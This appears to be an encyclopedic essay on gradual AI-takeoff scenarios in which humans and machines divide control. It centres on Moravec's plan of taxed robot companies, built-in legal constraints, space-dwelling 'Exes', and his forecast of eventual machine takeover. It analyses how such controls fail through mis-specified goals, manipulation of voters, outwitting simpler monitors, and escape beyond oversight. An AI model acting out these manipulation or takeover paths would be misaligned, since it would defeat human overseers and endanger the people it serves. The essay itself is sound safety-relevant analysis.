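# Gradual-transition scenarios in which humans and machine intelligence divide control of the world

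## What it would mean to divide the world with machines

Gradual-transition scenarios are forecasts in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence over years or decades, and people end up holding part of the world while machines expand through the rest. Depending on the writer, people may keep the Earth, an income from shares, or some fraction of whatever humans and machines together come to control. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the first full model of such a transition in *The Age of Robots*, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have since proposed others. Other forecasters instead expect a single machine system to improve so quickly that it ends up with everything.

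Much of the argument rests on simple ideas from outside computer science: what it means to own something, what keeps a border in place, and what happens to wages when the supply of workers is unlimited. "Humans keep a share" can mean several different things, and some of them would be worth much less to humans than the phrase suggests.

### Territory, resources and authority

A division of control is a lasting arrangement in which humans and machines each hold some territory, resources or authority. Territory is a place, such as a valley, a continent or a planet. Resources are things of economic value, such as energy, metals, machinery and claims on income. Authority is the power to make rules and enforce them.

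A national government has all of these at once, so they are easy to confuse, but political philosophers distinguish between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* treats territory as the area in which a state has jurisdiction, meaning the right to make and enforce law, and distinguishes this from owning the land. Miller's *Territorial Rights* (2012) divides what states claim into jurisdiction, the territory's resources and control of its borders. A government can have some of these without the others. A Canadian province, for example, runs its own schools, hospitals and roads and regulates its natural resources, but has no border controls with neighboring provinces.

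A passive shareholder, such as a retired teacher whose pension fund owns a sliver of a mining company, has a valuable resource, since the dividends may grow for the rest of her life. She has no territory, because she has no right to live on the mine's land. She also has almost no authority, because the fund votes the shares and the board makes the decisions. Even if she did vote, she would be voting on the company's affairs, not on the laws that oblige the company to pay her. If the managers and the courts stopped honouring her claim, she would have nothing to fall back on.

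The elephants in a nature reserve are in the opposite position. They have a territory, and wardens keep farmers out of it, but they cannot lease the grazing or sell the timber as an owner could, and they had no say in where the fence went. A government that finds oil under the reserve can redraw its boundaries. The elephants may live very well in the meantime, perhaps better than the teacher, but only for as long as people want them to. People can also harm them from outside the reserve, for example by building a dam upstream that dries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) observes that plots of land abut one another, so what one owner does always affects the neighbours.

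Authority can also come without ownership. The same entry gives the example of a building in a historic district, whose owner may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not replace it with a skyscraper. The city does not own the building, but it has final authority over part of what happens to it.

A promise that humans will keep the Earth or stay rich leaves open how much authority they will have. The Earth might be a sovereign planet or a large reserve, and rich humans might be rulers or pensioners. Of land, wealth and authority, authority seems the best to hold, since whoever makes the rules can usually redistribute the other two. It also depends most plainly on having force available.

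### Who enforces the claim

Ownership depends on force too, though people in peaceful countries seldom notice. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and decides to close it, but her employees occupy the building to keep it running. She calls the police, who evict them at public expense. Because others enforce her right to the factory, she can own far more than she could defend herself.

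Philosophers disagree about where such rights come from. Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign creates them, because nothing is "mine" until an authority strong enough to keep the peace lays down the rules. David Hume thought they could grow out of ordinary dealings, as people discover that each does better by leaving the others' possessions alone. John Locke held that people could own things before any government existed, because they had mixed their labour with them. The dispute matters a good deal for what people deserve but less for what they will actually keep, because even Locke's owners set up a government to protect their holdings.

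If machines are stronger than any human police force, human officers cannot evict a machine that takes Jennifer's factory. She needs other machines to do it, and they must be either willing or unable to refuse. Hobbes's solution therefore works only if the sovereign has reason to care about human claims. Hume's convention of mutual restraint holds when each side has something to fear or gain from the other, but a party that could easily take everything gains little by holding back. It might still hold back, for example because it relies on the same convention in its dealings with other machines. That is a serious argument, but anyone who relies on it has to make it. A model in which humans "own" half the solar system is incomplete until it specifies who would enforce that ownership and why they would do so.

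### One power or several

Much depends on how many powers there are at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers persist after advanced AI arrives.

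A singleton is like a landlord who owns a whole shopping centre, decides who trades where and on what terms, and has no rival landlords inside it. A divided world is more like a market street where a dozen owners each hold a building and must put up with one another. The comparison is imperfect because a shopping centre's landlord still answers to the courts, while a singleton has no authority above it.

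Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce, so a singleton need not be a tyranny or a machine. He does not count a world government on Earth if independent space colonies lie within reach. A scheme that gives Earth to humans and space to independent machines would therefore be multipolar, even if Earth were united.

Humans could also hold a share of the world under a singleton. Unless they controlled the singleton, their share would be an allotment, because the singleton would set the taxes and draw the boundaries. This is not obviously worse than dividing the world among several powers. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever, and an allotment from a permanent, well-disposed power could be safer than a border with a dozen unstable ones. But an ill-disposed singleton would be just as permanent.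 Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, so a division among several powers may turn out to be temporary.

### Competition and the things that cannot multiply

Several powers sharing the world means competition, and the kind that worries writers on this subject is Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its typical member earns only enough to keep existing. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that better harvests made people better off only for a time, because the population then grew until income per head fell back to its earlier level.

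On a street where anyone may open a noodle stall, people keep opening them until the typical stall earns just about enough to pay for its keeper's food and rent. Nobody on the street intends this, and no single stallholder can prevent it by being less greedy.

People in rich countries have largely escaped this because they do not have as many children as they could feed. Machines might not escape it, since a factory can turn out another worker whenever one more would pay for itself, and a computer can copy a program even faster. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) wrote that machines merely as clever as humans would cost less to produce and maintain, so the same resources would support more of them. As a hypothetical example, if a machine that does a clerk's work costs $2,000 a year to build and run, competition among machines pushes the pay for that work towards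 $2,000, and a clerk who needs $20,000 to live cannot take the job. Human wages would then fall below human subsistence, rather than just to it as in Malthus.

Some people in this picture are saved by owning a fixed factor, a productive resource whose supply nobody can increase. On the noodle street, the fixed factor is the pavement where the stalls stand. As more cooks compete for a place, the rent goes up, and whoever owns the pavement collects most of what the customers spend. Land on Earth is the standard example. If machines multiply while the supply of land stays the same, human landowners could grow very rich without working.

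This is a real reason for hope, and several models rely on it, but it helps people who own land and hurts those who rent. Owners under threat also can't move their land, and the rent it earns makes it worth seizing. Whether a factor is fixed also depends on where the machines can go. If they can build from asteroids as cheaply as from ore on Earth, Earth's land stops being the bottleneck. Its owners then earn less, though they may also have less to fear.

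### How slow is slow

The speed of the change matters to every scheme for dividing control, because laws, ownership and habits of restraint take time to adapt, and a system that outgrows everyone in a few weeks need not bargain with anyone. In a gradual transition, or slow takeoff, machines rise from human-level to far superhuman capability over years or decades, and many actors share in the rise. In a fast takeoff, the same rise takes months or less, so one system can outgrow all others before they respond.

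Writers disagree on the boundaries between slow, moderate and fast takeoffs. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines slow takeoffs as lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones as lasting months or years, and fast ones as lasting minutes to days. Many people who say they expect a slow takeoff are describing a moderate one on that scale.

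In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a measurable test for whether a takeoff is slow. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than two decades. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore bring extreme upheaval, and it need not be far off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* rightly objects that the word leads people to assume advanced AI will arrive later.

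*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then swamp the rest almost at once, so output would jump even though the technology had advanced slowly. A commenter responded with a calculation. It assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when human and AI output are equal, at 1 unit each. A year later AI output is 3 units, and the total has risen from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

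It only just counts as a slow takeoff, however. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output is half of human output. By then the economy has grown by only about 50% over four years, so this is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. In this simple model, the dividing line is roughly a tripling per year, so the strength of the objection depends on how fast AI output grows.

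A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This avoids waiting for output statistics. Neither measure tracks control directly, since a government could lose control of its own machines in a year of ordinary economic growth or keep it through a decade of extraordinary growth.

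A division of control requires more than one actor, and neither measure shows how many there are. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the economist Robin Hanson's expectation that AI would resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. But one laboratory could also pull ahead slowly over ten years and finish with no rivals, so a long transition does not by itself produce a division.

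### Five questions for any model

1. Where do the machines grow? Machines in the asteroid belt want different things from machines in the next street, which bid for the same land and electricity as people do.

2. What do humans keep: territory, resources, authority or some mixture? It also matters which humans. A model that saves shareholders may do nothing for someone who never owned a share.

3. What secures it? The answer has to name an enforcer that is still strong enough after machines have overtaken people, and a reason for it to act.

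4. What does competition do to it? An arrangement can be sound on the first day and wear away afterwards, if the firms, countries or machines that give least to humans grow fastest.

5. How slow must the change be? Some arrangements need decades, because voters must pass laws or families must acquire property. Others could survive a few frantic years, provided that no single system gets out of reach of the rest.

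## Moravec's plan for Earth: taxed robot companies and retired humans

Moravec expected machines to match people by about 2040. He thought people would then retire comfortably on Earth, supported by taxes on robot companies. He set out the plan in *The Age of Robots* (1993) and revised it in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998). In both versions, humans keep the planet, receive a generous income and are the only voters. In 1993 Moravec thought people could secure that income by owning the companies as well as taxing them, but by 1998 he expected competition to squeeze the owners out.

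### Four generations of robots

Moravec's timetable loosely follows the evolution of animal brains. Each generation of "universal" robots lasts about ten years and has roughly as much computing power as the factory used to train the previous generation. He measures that power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Dates | Computing power | Animal equivalent | New ability |
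|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Moves about and handles objects in ordinary buildings, following fixed programs |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulates its surroundings and rehearses a task before trying it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasons, understands language and designs its own successors |

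The last power figure looks like a mistake. The two earlier steps each multiply the power about thirtyfold, and elsewhere in the essay Moravec puts the human brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. He later raised that estimate to 100 trillion instructions a second, according to *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of the book. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers of that power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

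Moravec expected cheap general-purpose household robots to come first and machine language and reasoning to come last. By 2026 machines have much of that language and reasoning ability, but such robots are still not a common purchase.

### Why a service economy runs out of money

When automation put people out of work in the industrial revolution, the eventual remedy was shorter hours, which spread the remaining work over more workers. Moravec thought this remedy had reached its limit, because robots would displace labour so broadly that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing to keep everyone employed.

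Moravec argued that people could not support themselves by amusing and looking after one another while robots ran the farms and factories. In an imaginary valley, ten people run the farms and mills, and ninety are barbers, cooks and musicians. The ten spend their wages on haircuts and concerts, and the ninety spend what they earn on bread. Then robots replace the ten. The ninety still buy bread from the farms, but the robots don't buy anything from them. They can go on serving each other, but every loaf they buy leaves less money among them. Bread becomes very cheap, because robots make it cheaply and the customers have little to spend. In what Moravec calls the ridiculous extreme, the robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can afford.

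A government could print more money, but people would still have nothing to offer that a robot farm needs.

Moravec then adds owners to the story. Better machines can replace workers but not shareholders, because owning shares requires no skill. Under present law, someone who invested in a thriving business can collect dividends for as long as she keeps her shares. If a family in the valley owns the farms, it can spend its dividends on concerts, and some of the money circulates again. Moravec compares this with feudal and classical societies, in which serfs or slaves did the work that robots do in his story, and land took the place of capital. A working population between the lords and serfs made its living largely by serving the privileged. The most successful sold to the gentry, while the rest lived less well by trading with each other.

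Moravec did not think this arrangement would last in a democracy. The "commoners" of the robot age would have free time, good communications and the vote, and they would not put up with a small class of hereditary capitalists who did no work. He expected them to vote themselves an income from taxes on the robot industries.

### Lowering the pension age to birth

Moravec thought the United States could do this through Social Security, its existing state pension. The government had presented it as a savings fund, but it actually passes money from workers to the retired. He expected it to need a subsidy from general taxes once the large generation born after the Second World War retired. If taxes on robot companies supplied that subsidy, Congress could gradually enlarge it and lower the retirement age until most of the population was living on a pension. Moravec acknowledged that the payments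 could have another name, but he liked "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole "original-model human race".

In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec adds that the scheme would take in people who had lost their work to automation, one age bracket at a time, starting with the oldest. This order does not match the way jobs disappear. In the 1998 book, Moravec pictured robots entering at the bottom of the job market and pushing people upwards until they left through the top. Case objected that computers were removing jobs from the middle, such as those of skilled production workers and middle managers, while people above and below stayed employed. Age does not decide who loses work first in either account. A bookkeeper who lost her job to automation at twenty-eight might wait decades for the pension age to come down to her, so the plan would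 need some other benefit in the meantime.

### Shares for everyone, and why they might fail

James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested a different remedy in the early 1980s. He would have given every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Everyone would be a capitalist, and most people would live on the income. Those who squandered their stock could work for the others. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* makes a related case for workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, through shares, stock options or pay linked to profits. Governments could instead tax the owners and redistribute the money, but according to the article, societies are not moving in that direction.

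Shares are harder for a government to take away than pensions, because a parliament can cut a pension by passing a smaller budget but would have to expropriate shares. But people can sell their shares, and then their children start with nothing. The trusts could issue a new stake to every newborn, but that stake would have to come out of somebody else's holding, which brings back redistribution.

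By 1998 Moravec had a deeper objection to relying on ownership. Dewdney's review of the book, *We, robots?* (1999), reports Moravec's prediction that capitalism will end within a century, because companies that "squander resources by paying their owners" will become uncompetitive. As an illustration, suppose that two robot companies start at the same size and each earn 10% a year on their assets. One pays three-tenths of its profit to shareholders and grows at 7% a year, while the other pays out nothing and grows at 10%. The second company will be about twice the size of the first after twenty-five years and about four times the size after fifty. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes the companies in Moravec's book as "owned only nominally by people".

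The second company's shareholders are richer on paper, and investors today happily hold shares that pay no dividend, because they can sell them or eventually replace managers who never pay. Moravec's prediction therefore also assumes that human owners will be unable to make a superintelligent management part with its profits. That seems plausible if the managers are far cleverer than the owners, but it is a claim about power that does not follow from competition alone.

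If he is right, Albus's trusts and any other plan for people to live on their investments would fail too, since a trust is also an owner that depends on dividends. Taxes are more reliable because they fall on every company in a jurisdiction, so paying them doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to its local competitors. A law could force every company to pay a dividend, but shareholders would then depend on the voters who passed it. In the 1998 version, people's income therefore depends on their votes.

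### Laws inside the machines

Votes are worth something only if the companies obey the laws that voters make. Moravec wanted the companies to keep roughly the legal position of corporations today. They could own property and make contracts, but they would have no right to life. Governments could fine, restrict or dissolve them, and rivals could drive them out of business. Robots would have no vote, and he saw neither precedent nor motive for giving them one. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage because robots could be designed to enjoy the role, unlike human slaves, who must be controlled by force and constant vigilance.

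The main safeguard is inside the company's mind, which Moravec divides into two parts. Large reasoning and simulation modules predict the results of the company's possible actions. Much simpler conditioning modules rate those results as good or bad, and so determine what the company wants. Lawmakers would control the conditioning modules by writing into them an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", the rules in his fiction that forbid robots to harm people. This version might include all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, and weightings to settle conflicts between them.

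Suppose such a company finds a way to hide its profits from the tax office. Its planning modules calculate how much money it would save, but its conditioning modules mark the outcome as repellent, so the company drops the idea without an inspector having to catch it. Moravec thought such companies would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He did expect them to interpret the rules creatively, so people would need to tune the laws for a while to make them work as intended.

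Accidents and human malice could still produce a rogue company. Police clauses in the built-in law would make law-abiding companies act together against it, first by refusing to deal with it and then, if necessary, by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors. Moravec also wanted limits on what companies could sell to people. He thought unaided humans could do little damage in a world full of robot sentries and bodyguards, so an attacker would have to buy dangerous powers from a company, and the law would prevent the sale.

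In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws that controlled them, and he expected this to occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

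The police clauses are a reasonable defence against a single rogue company, because the other companies still want to obey the law and can overpower the rogue. They are a much weaker defence against a mistake in the law that all the companies follow. For example, if the conditioning modules gave too much weight to customers' reports that they are content, every company would have a reason to produce such reports by whatever means worked, and none would regard the others as criminals for doing it. Breaking up large companies would not help, because the smaller companies would have the same motives.

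Another problem is that simple modules judge the plans of a very clever one. As the planner improves, it will find more outcomes that score well on the rules but that the lawmakers would have hated. Tuning can correct the cases people notice, but this gets harder as the schemes become more complicated.

### Leaving the human race

Moravec took seriously the possibility that a person could escape these laws, which bind companies, by turning into something like a robot. His earlier book *Mind Children* speculated about replacing every part of a human body and brain with a superior artificial substitute while preserving the person. Someone who did this could become as dangerous as a rogue company, with no law built into her motives. He expected that if governments banned the practice, people would do it in secret, leading to ugly confrontations when others found out. If governments allowed it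 freely, transformed people might trample the planet, even by accident.

Moravec's compromise would let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being, and with it the protection of the corporate police, their subsidised income, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom in space and a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead there. Moravec thought voters might let people hedge by leaving behind one copy of themselves, with its mind altered to prefer staying.

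The rule protects the other voters from neighbours who could overpower them. It also weakens the electorate relative to the companies it has to govern, because it sends away the people best able to understand those companies. The companies keep improving while the remaining voters stay within human limits. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because intelligence comes in degrees and people could gain a lot from a small enhancement beyond the limit. Robots would be the natural inspectors, so people would have to trust the companies' machines to determine who still counted as human.

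Dewdney noticed that Moravec's regulations all serve to move superintelligences off the planet, where they can compete and absorb one another freely. Whether the people who stay behind can run the Earth is a separate question from what the superintelligences do in space.

### Voters whom the companies can steer

The first difficulty for those who stay is manipulation by the companies, which follows from Moravec's own account of how they make money. Ordinary goods become too cheap to be very profitable, so a company has to keep inventing things that jaded human customers will pay for, and to do that it builds ever more accurate models of human psychology. Moravec expected the companies to look into the workings of human minds and manipulate them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". They would mean no harm and would just be doing their job.

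The same customers vote on the companies' taxes. A company that can persuade someone to want a new kind of holiday can probably persuade her to want a lower tax rate, and taxes are its biggest expense. The built-in law could forbid political persuasion, but that would be difficult to define. A household robot that a family trusts for advice on health, money and quarrels will influence how the family votes even if it never mentions an election. Moravec told Platt that his fourth-generation robot would explain to its owner why she shouldn't do something she wanted to do, "because it loves you". The robot might usually be right, but its owner would have no good way to check.

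This matters more in the 1998 version of the plan than in the 1993 one. Shareholders who are easy to persuade still have their shares until someone talks them into selling. But if only the vote protects people's income, a company that can change votes can legally take that income away.

### Retirement on the Gulf model

Moravec pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as evidence that people can live well without needing to work. Oil pays for foreign workers there, who play the role of robots in his analogy. Citizens get free health care and schooling, and either undemanding government jobs or welfare. By his account, life expectancy and literacy were among the highest in the world, and most citizens seemed content simply to live their lives. He also mentioned prosperous Switzerland, the heirs of rich families, and hunter-gatherers who in a good climate could find several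 days' food in an afternoon.

The Gulf states are fair, if rosy, evidence about happiness, but a much worse guide to what would keep the pensions funded. Moravec's retired humans rely on elections, whereas ruling families in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates decide how much of the oil money citizens receive. Those families have shared a good deal of it, which Moravec attributes to a tribal tradition. Because that tradition concerns sharing within the tribe, it is little evidence about whether machines from outside it would share.

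Political scientists call a country a rentier state when its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Many think this weakens the citizens. A government that depends on income tax needs people to be healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate, so they can bargain with it by striking or refusing to pay, but a government funded by oil can do without most of this. Moravec's pensioners would have even less to bargain with, because robots would also serve as police and soldiers.

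Norway is the usual counterexample, and it is a better precedent for Moravec than the ones he chose. It was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has stayed one while saving much of the oil money in a public fund. A country that enters the robot age with strong elections and courts might keep them too. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army, which gives them some leverage over the government besides their votes. Moravec's plan would gradually remove that leverage.

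The foreign workers are the weakest part of the comparison. They are people, so Moravec's remark to Blair that "almost everybody is rich there" is true only if one leaves them out. They are also much weaker than the states that employ them, which can send them home, whereas Moravec's robots would be stronger and cleverer than their employers. In 1993 he wrote that only poorer neighbouring countries endangered the stability of these states. Iraq had invaded Kuwait less than three years earlier, and the Kuwaitis got their country back because a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. Rich people who rely on others to defend them need a strong ally, and in Moravec's plan the only available allies are the companies.

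### Taxing companies that can move

Moravec expected companies to shop around for low taxes. He thought nations would give way to small "tribes", each taxing the companies in its area and sharing out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive companies away, and he thought it would learn moderation, as earlier tribes did after exhausting their hunting grounds. He also thought poor countries could attract companies by offering sites and raw materials at a lower tax rate, once companies no longer needed a trained population.

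He may have underestimated how far tax competition would go. Today a company that moves to a tax haven usually has to leave most of its workers and suppliers behind, which limits how many move. A fully automated company can take its whole workforce with it. Suppose robot industries make $5 trillion a year in profit and will settle wherever the tax rate is lowest. A country of 50 million people needs $2 trillion to pay each of them $40,000 a year, a tax rate of 40%. A tribe of 50,000 can pay the same pension with $2 billion, a rate of 0.04%. The tribe can undercut the country and still make its own members rich. Under free competition, people in a few small places would then receive very good pensions, and most of humanity would receive very little.

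Moravec told Blair that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion" and suggested international rules, perhaps through something like the United Nations or the World Bank. In 2021 more than 130 countries did agree on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%, though not all have put it into effect. The robot economy would need a much higher minimum, and every small country would have a strong reason to set a lower rate.

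Governments could try to avoid the problem by taxing sales, because a company's customers remain on Earth even if its factory moves to an asteroid. But a sales tax does not raise enough money once pensions are the only human income. If people receive $100 in pensions and spend all of it, a 30% tax on their spending brings back $30, and the government must find the other $70 elsewhere before it can pay the next $100. It could tax land, energy or trade between companies. A land tax is the hardest to escape, but only for companies that need to be on Earth, and Moravec expected high taxes to push the large facilities into space.

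Each company needs customers because it must pay its own taxes, but the companies as a group do not. Together they earn from people only what they have already paid in tax, and they also supply the goods. If they could all stop paying at once, they would lose their customers and be better off. The prospect of sales therefore cannot keep them in the system. They stay because the law is built into their motives and other companies are ready to enforce it. A mistake in writing that law would put the pensions at risk even if the voters never changed their minds.

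### How long it takes and how long it lasts

The plan needs decades. Lowering the pension age from 65 to birth over fifty years would mean cutting it by a little over a year annually, which Congress might manage. Doing it in five years would mean cutting it by thirteen years annually while also inventing taxes to replace those on wages. Tuning the companies' laws also takes time, because people can correct a creative interpretation only after they have seen it. Voters are in a better position to write those laws early, while the companies still need human workers, than later, when they don't.

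Moravec told Platt that his projection of the future was at least 50% probable, but he never claimed that the retirement would be permanent. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* compares "tame" superintelligences to grown children whose elderly parents have persuaded them to provide care. With planning and diligent maintenance, people could induce such machines to protect and support them "for a while". Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children and was content for people to bow out once they could no longer contribute. He believed the future belonged to the "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints, which he expected to grow up in space.

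## Moravec's space frontier and whether its border holds

Moravec's plan leaves Earth to people and everything beyond it to machines, though the first machines to leave would go on company business. In *The Age of Robots*, voters put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on the ground, while demanding customers force companies into ever bigger research projects. A company can avoid the taxes and still expand its research by moving its laboratories into space, where sunlight is constant and an escaped experimental microbe would be far from people. Robots are suited to space because they need no air and their electronics work well in a vacuum.

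Instead of shipping a whole laboratory, the company would send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or minor moon, where robots would dig up ore, collect sunlight and build more robots. Moravec had sketched such factories in 1978 and noted that they grow exponentially if they reproduce faster than they wear out. A ten-tonne colony that doubles every year weighs about 10,000 tonnes after ten years and ten million after twenty. He thought Earth's Moon might be off limits, at least to anyone who would change how it looks, but there are thousands of asteroids that nobody would mind losing. Once the division had grown, it might only radio product designs home and receive news of what customers liked.

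This works while the parent company stays in business. If the parent fails, Moravec told Platt, its research division is left in space with no supervision and becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". His system relies partly on the threat of bankruptcy to keep companies on Earth in line, so it would regularly leave divisions in space unsupervised. If a thousand companies had divisions there and 2% of the companies failed each year, twenty divisions a year would lose their owners.

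### Exes and what they eat

Moravec called these free agents Exes. An ex-company is a division whose parent has failed, and an ex-human is a person who has given up human status, taken the severance payment and left. An ex-company starts with the law that people wrote into its motives, while an ex-human has no such law. Moravec did not expect this difference to last. A mining company that never meets people and owes no tax seldom uses a rule about either, and when it redesigns itself, no voters are there to insist that it keep the rule. Both kinds of Exes would also trade design tips until their origins were hard to tell.

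Moravec expected the machines in space to specialise, as living species do. Some would defend territory close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. They would barter inventions and even whole personalities. Parasites would evolve, many from parts of larger beings. Moravec compared this to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures might be as big as planets. He thought most conflicts would end in a compromise or a merger, because the parties could foresee how a fight would go. He told Platt that fighting also wastes energy and lets a third party eat the pieces.

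This peace would not reliably protect the weak. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and the neighbours then use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thought this might happen routinely to people who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes. A woman who took her severance payment at sixty would set up her homestead among machines that had been improving themselves for decades. He compared such emigrants to newly hatched turtles trying to reach the sea while birds hunt them. Some might negotiate the terms of their absorption beforehand. The people who remain on Earth would be slower than any of these emigrants, so they would be safe only if Exes treated them differently from how they treat each other.

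### Reasons to expect decency

Moravec thought Exes would mostly be decent. He expected each Ex to keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles while freely changing its detailed design, because even a very clever mind cannot foresee all the consequences of redesigning itself. He thought ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law. Ex-humans would probably stay humane, since he saw no reason anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

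Moravec also relied on reputation. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember the conduct of billions, much as a credit bureau does. Cheats would struggle to find partners, and because Exes are immortal, a bad name could last a very long time. This is a good argument that Exes would trade honestly with each other, but a much weaker one that people with nothing to trade would be safe. A bad reputation deters only conduct that worries potential partners. In Moravec's own ecology, Exes routinely eat their slower neighbours and still do business with each other, so an Ex that took over Earth might not worry its partners either.

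Constitutions seem the better hope, but Moravec expected them to evolve. If one Ex alters a principle and does better as a result, Exes with the altered version slowly become more numerous. A principle that protects Earth hardly holds an Ex back while there are asteroids to spare, so it could survive for a long time. It becomes a serious disadvantage when the easily reached material has gone, which is also when people would need it most. It is hard to guess how quickly it would then disappear, because Exes rebuild themselves more than they breed, and a small population of long-lived minds that refuse to question their principles might keep a disadvantageous one for a very long time.

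### The planetary defence clause

If decency fails, Moravec's fallback is force. The "police" clauses in the companies' built-in law, which make honest companies act together against a rogue, "might be expanded in scope to support a planetary defense". He gives the idea only this one sentence and does not describe the weapons or the chain of command. He also predicts that the frontier, with fewer restrictions and more competition, will develop faster than Earth's tame economy, which would put the defenders at a growing disadvantage. For example, if the Exes started with a hundredth of the industrial capacity of Earth's companies and doubled it every year, while the companies took four years to double theirs, the Exes would match them in about nine years. Five years after that, they would have more than thirteen times the companies' capacity.

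That sum leaves out some of the companies' advantages. Their supervised divisions are already in space and might grow there almost as fast as the wild ones, and the Exes may not cooperate in an attack. The companies could also act early, because an orphaned division is weakest on the day its parent fails, and a rival company could take it over then. A rule that every division in space must have a guardian company ready to step in would probably protect Earth better than a fleet built decades later. The rule would not cover ex-humans, and to inspect them, voters would have to break the promise of complete freedom.

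### Where Moravec thought it would end

Moravec did not expect the border to hold. He told Platt that the machines in space would soon turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available solar energy to run them. They would then compete to become smaller and cleverer, until they formed a sphere of computation that expanded towards Earth. Eventually they would want Earth too. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

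Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, gives a reason such machines might bother with one small planet. As they spread, undeveloped frontier shrinks as a share of their territory, and success depends increasingly on making better use of the matter and space they already hold. He estimated that a computer could store a person and her immediate surroundings in 10^18 bits, and a city of a million people in 10^24. At one bit for every hundred atoms, the solar system would have room for 10^30 such cities. Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so on the same assumptions it could hold 10^24 of these cities, compared with the several hundred it has now. To minds that value matter in this way, Earth would look like undeveloped land in the middle of a city, and the more they built around it, the more they would pay for it or gain by seizing it.

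Earth would also be in the most crowded region. Moravec told Blair that robots further out would surround those near Earth. Unable to expand, the inner robots would have to compete like white-collar workers, by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours, while the frontiersmen kept expanding at the edge.

Moravec consoled himself that the machines would preserve what they consumed. The discussion notes printed with *Pigs in Cyberspace* record a scenario he put to a conference audience, in which the machines make a deal for all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and give people an improved synthetic world to live in. In the book excerpt published with Blair's interview, the expanding bubble absorbs even early Exes in outbound starships, who live on as simulations without noticing the change. But he doubted that people who had to support themselves in such a world would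 stay human. A mind that spent resources on a simulated body and senses would be like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, and competition would push it to discard them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated copy of a person is that person. Even if it is, humans would no longer share control in this outcome, because the machines hosting the simulation could edit the simulated people or switch them off at will.

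### Forty-four doublings

Moravec wrote that superintelligence in space could grow "for a very long time" before it left even a faint trace on the galaxy. That does not mean Earth would be unaffected for as long, because the galaxy is much bigger than the space around one star.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 19 trillion times as much, so an economy starting from today's power use would need about 44 doublings to use the Sun's whole output. A single seed colony that started with ten megawatts would need about 21 doublings just to reach humanity's present level.

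People on Earth would get little warning. If the machines spread their collectors evenly around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight by the time they used 1% of the Sun's output. Earth would go dark before their use doubled seven more times.

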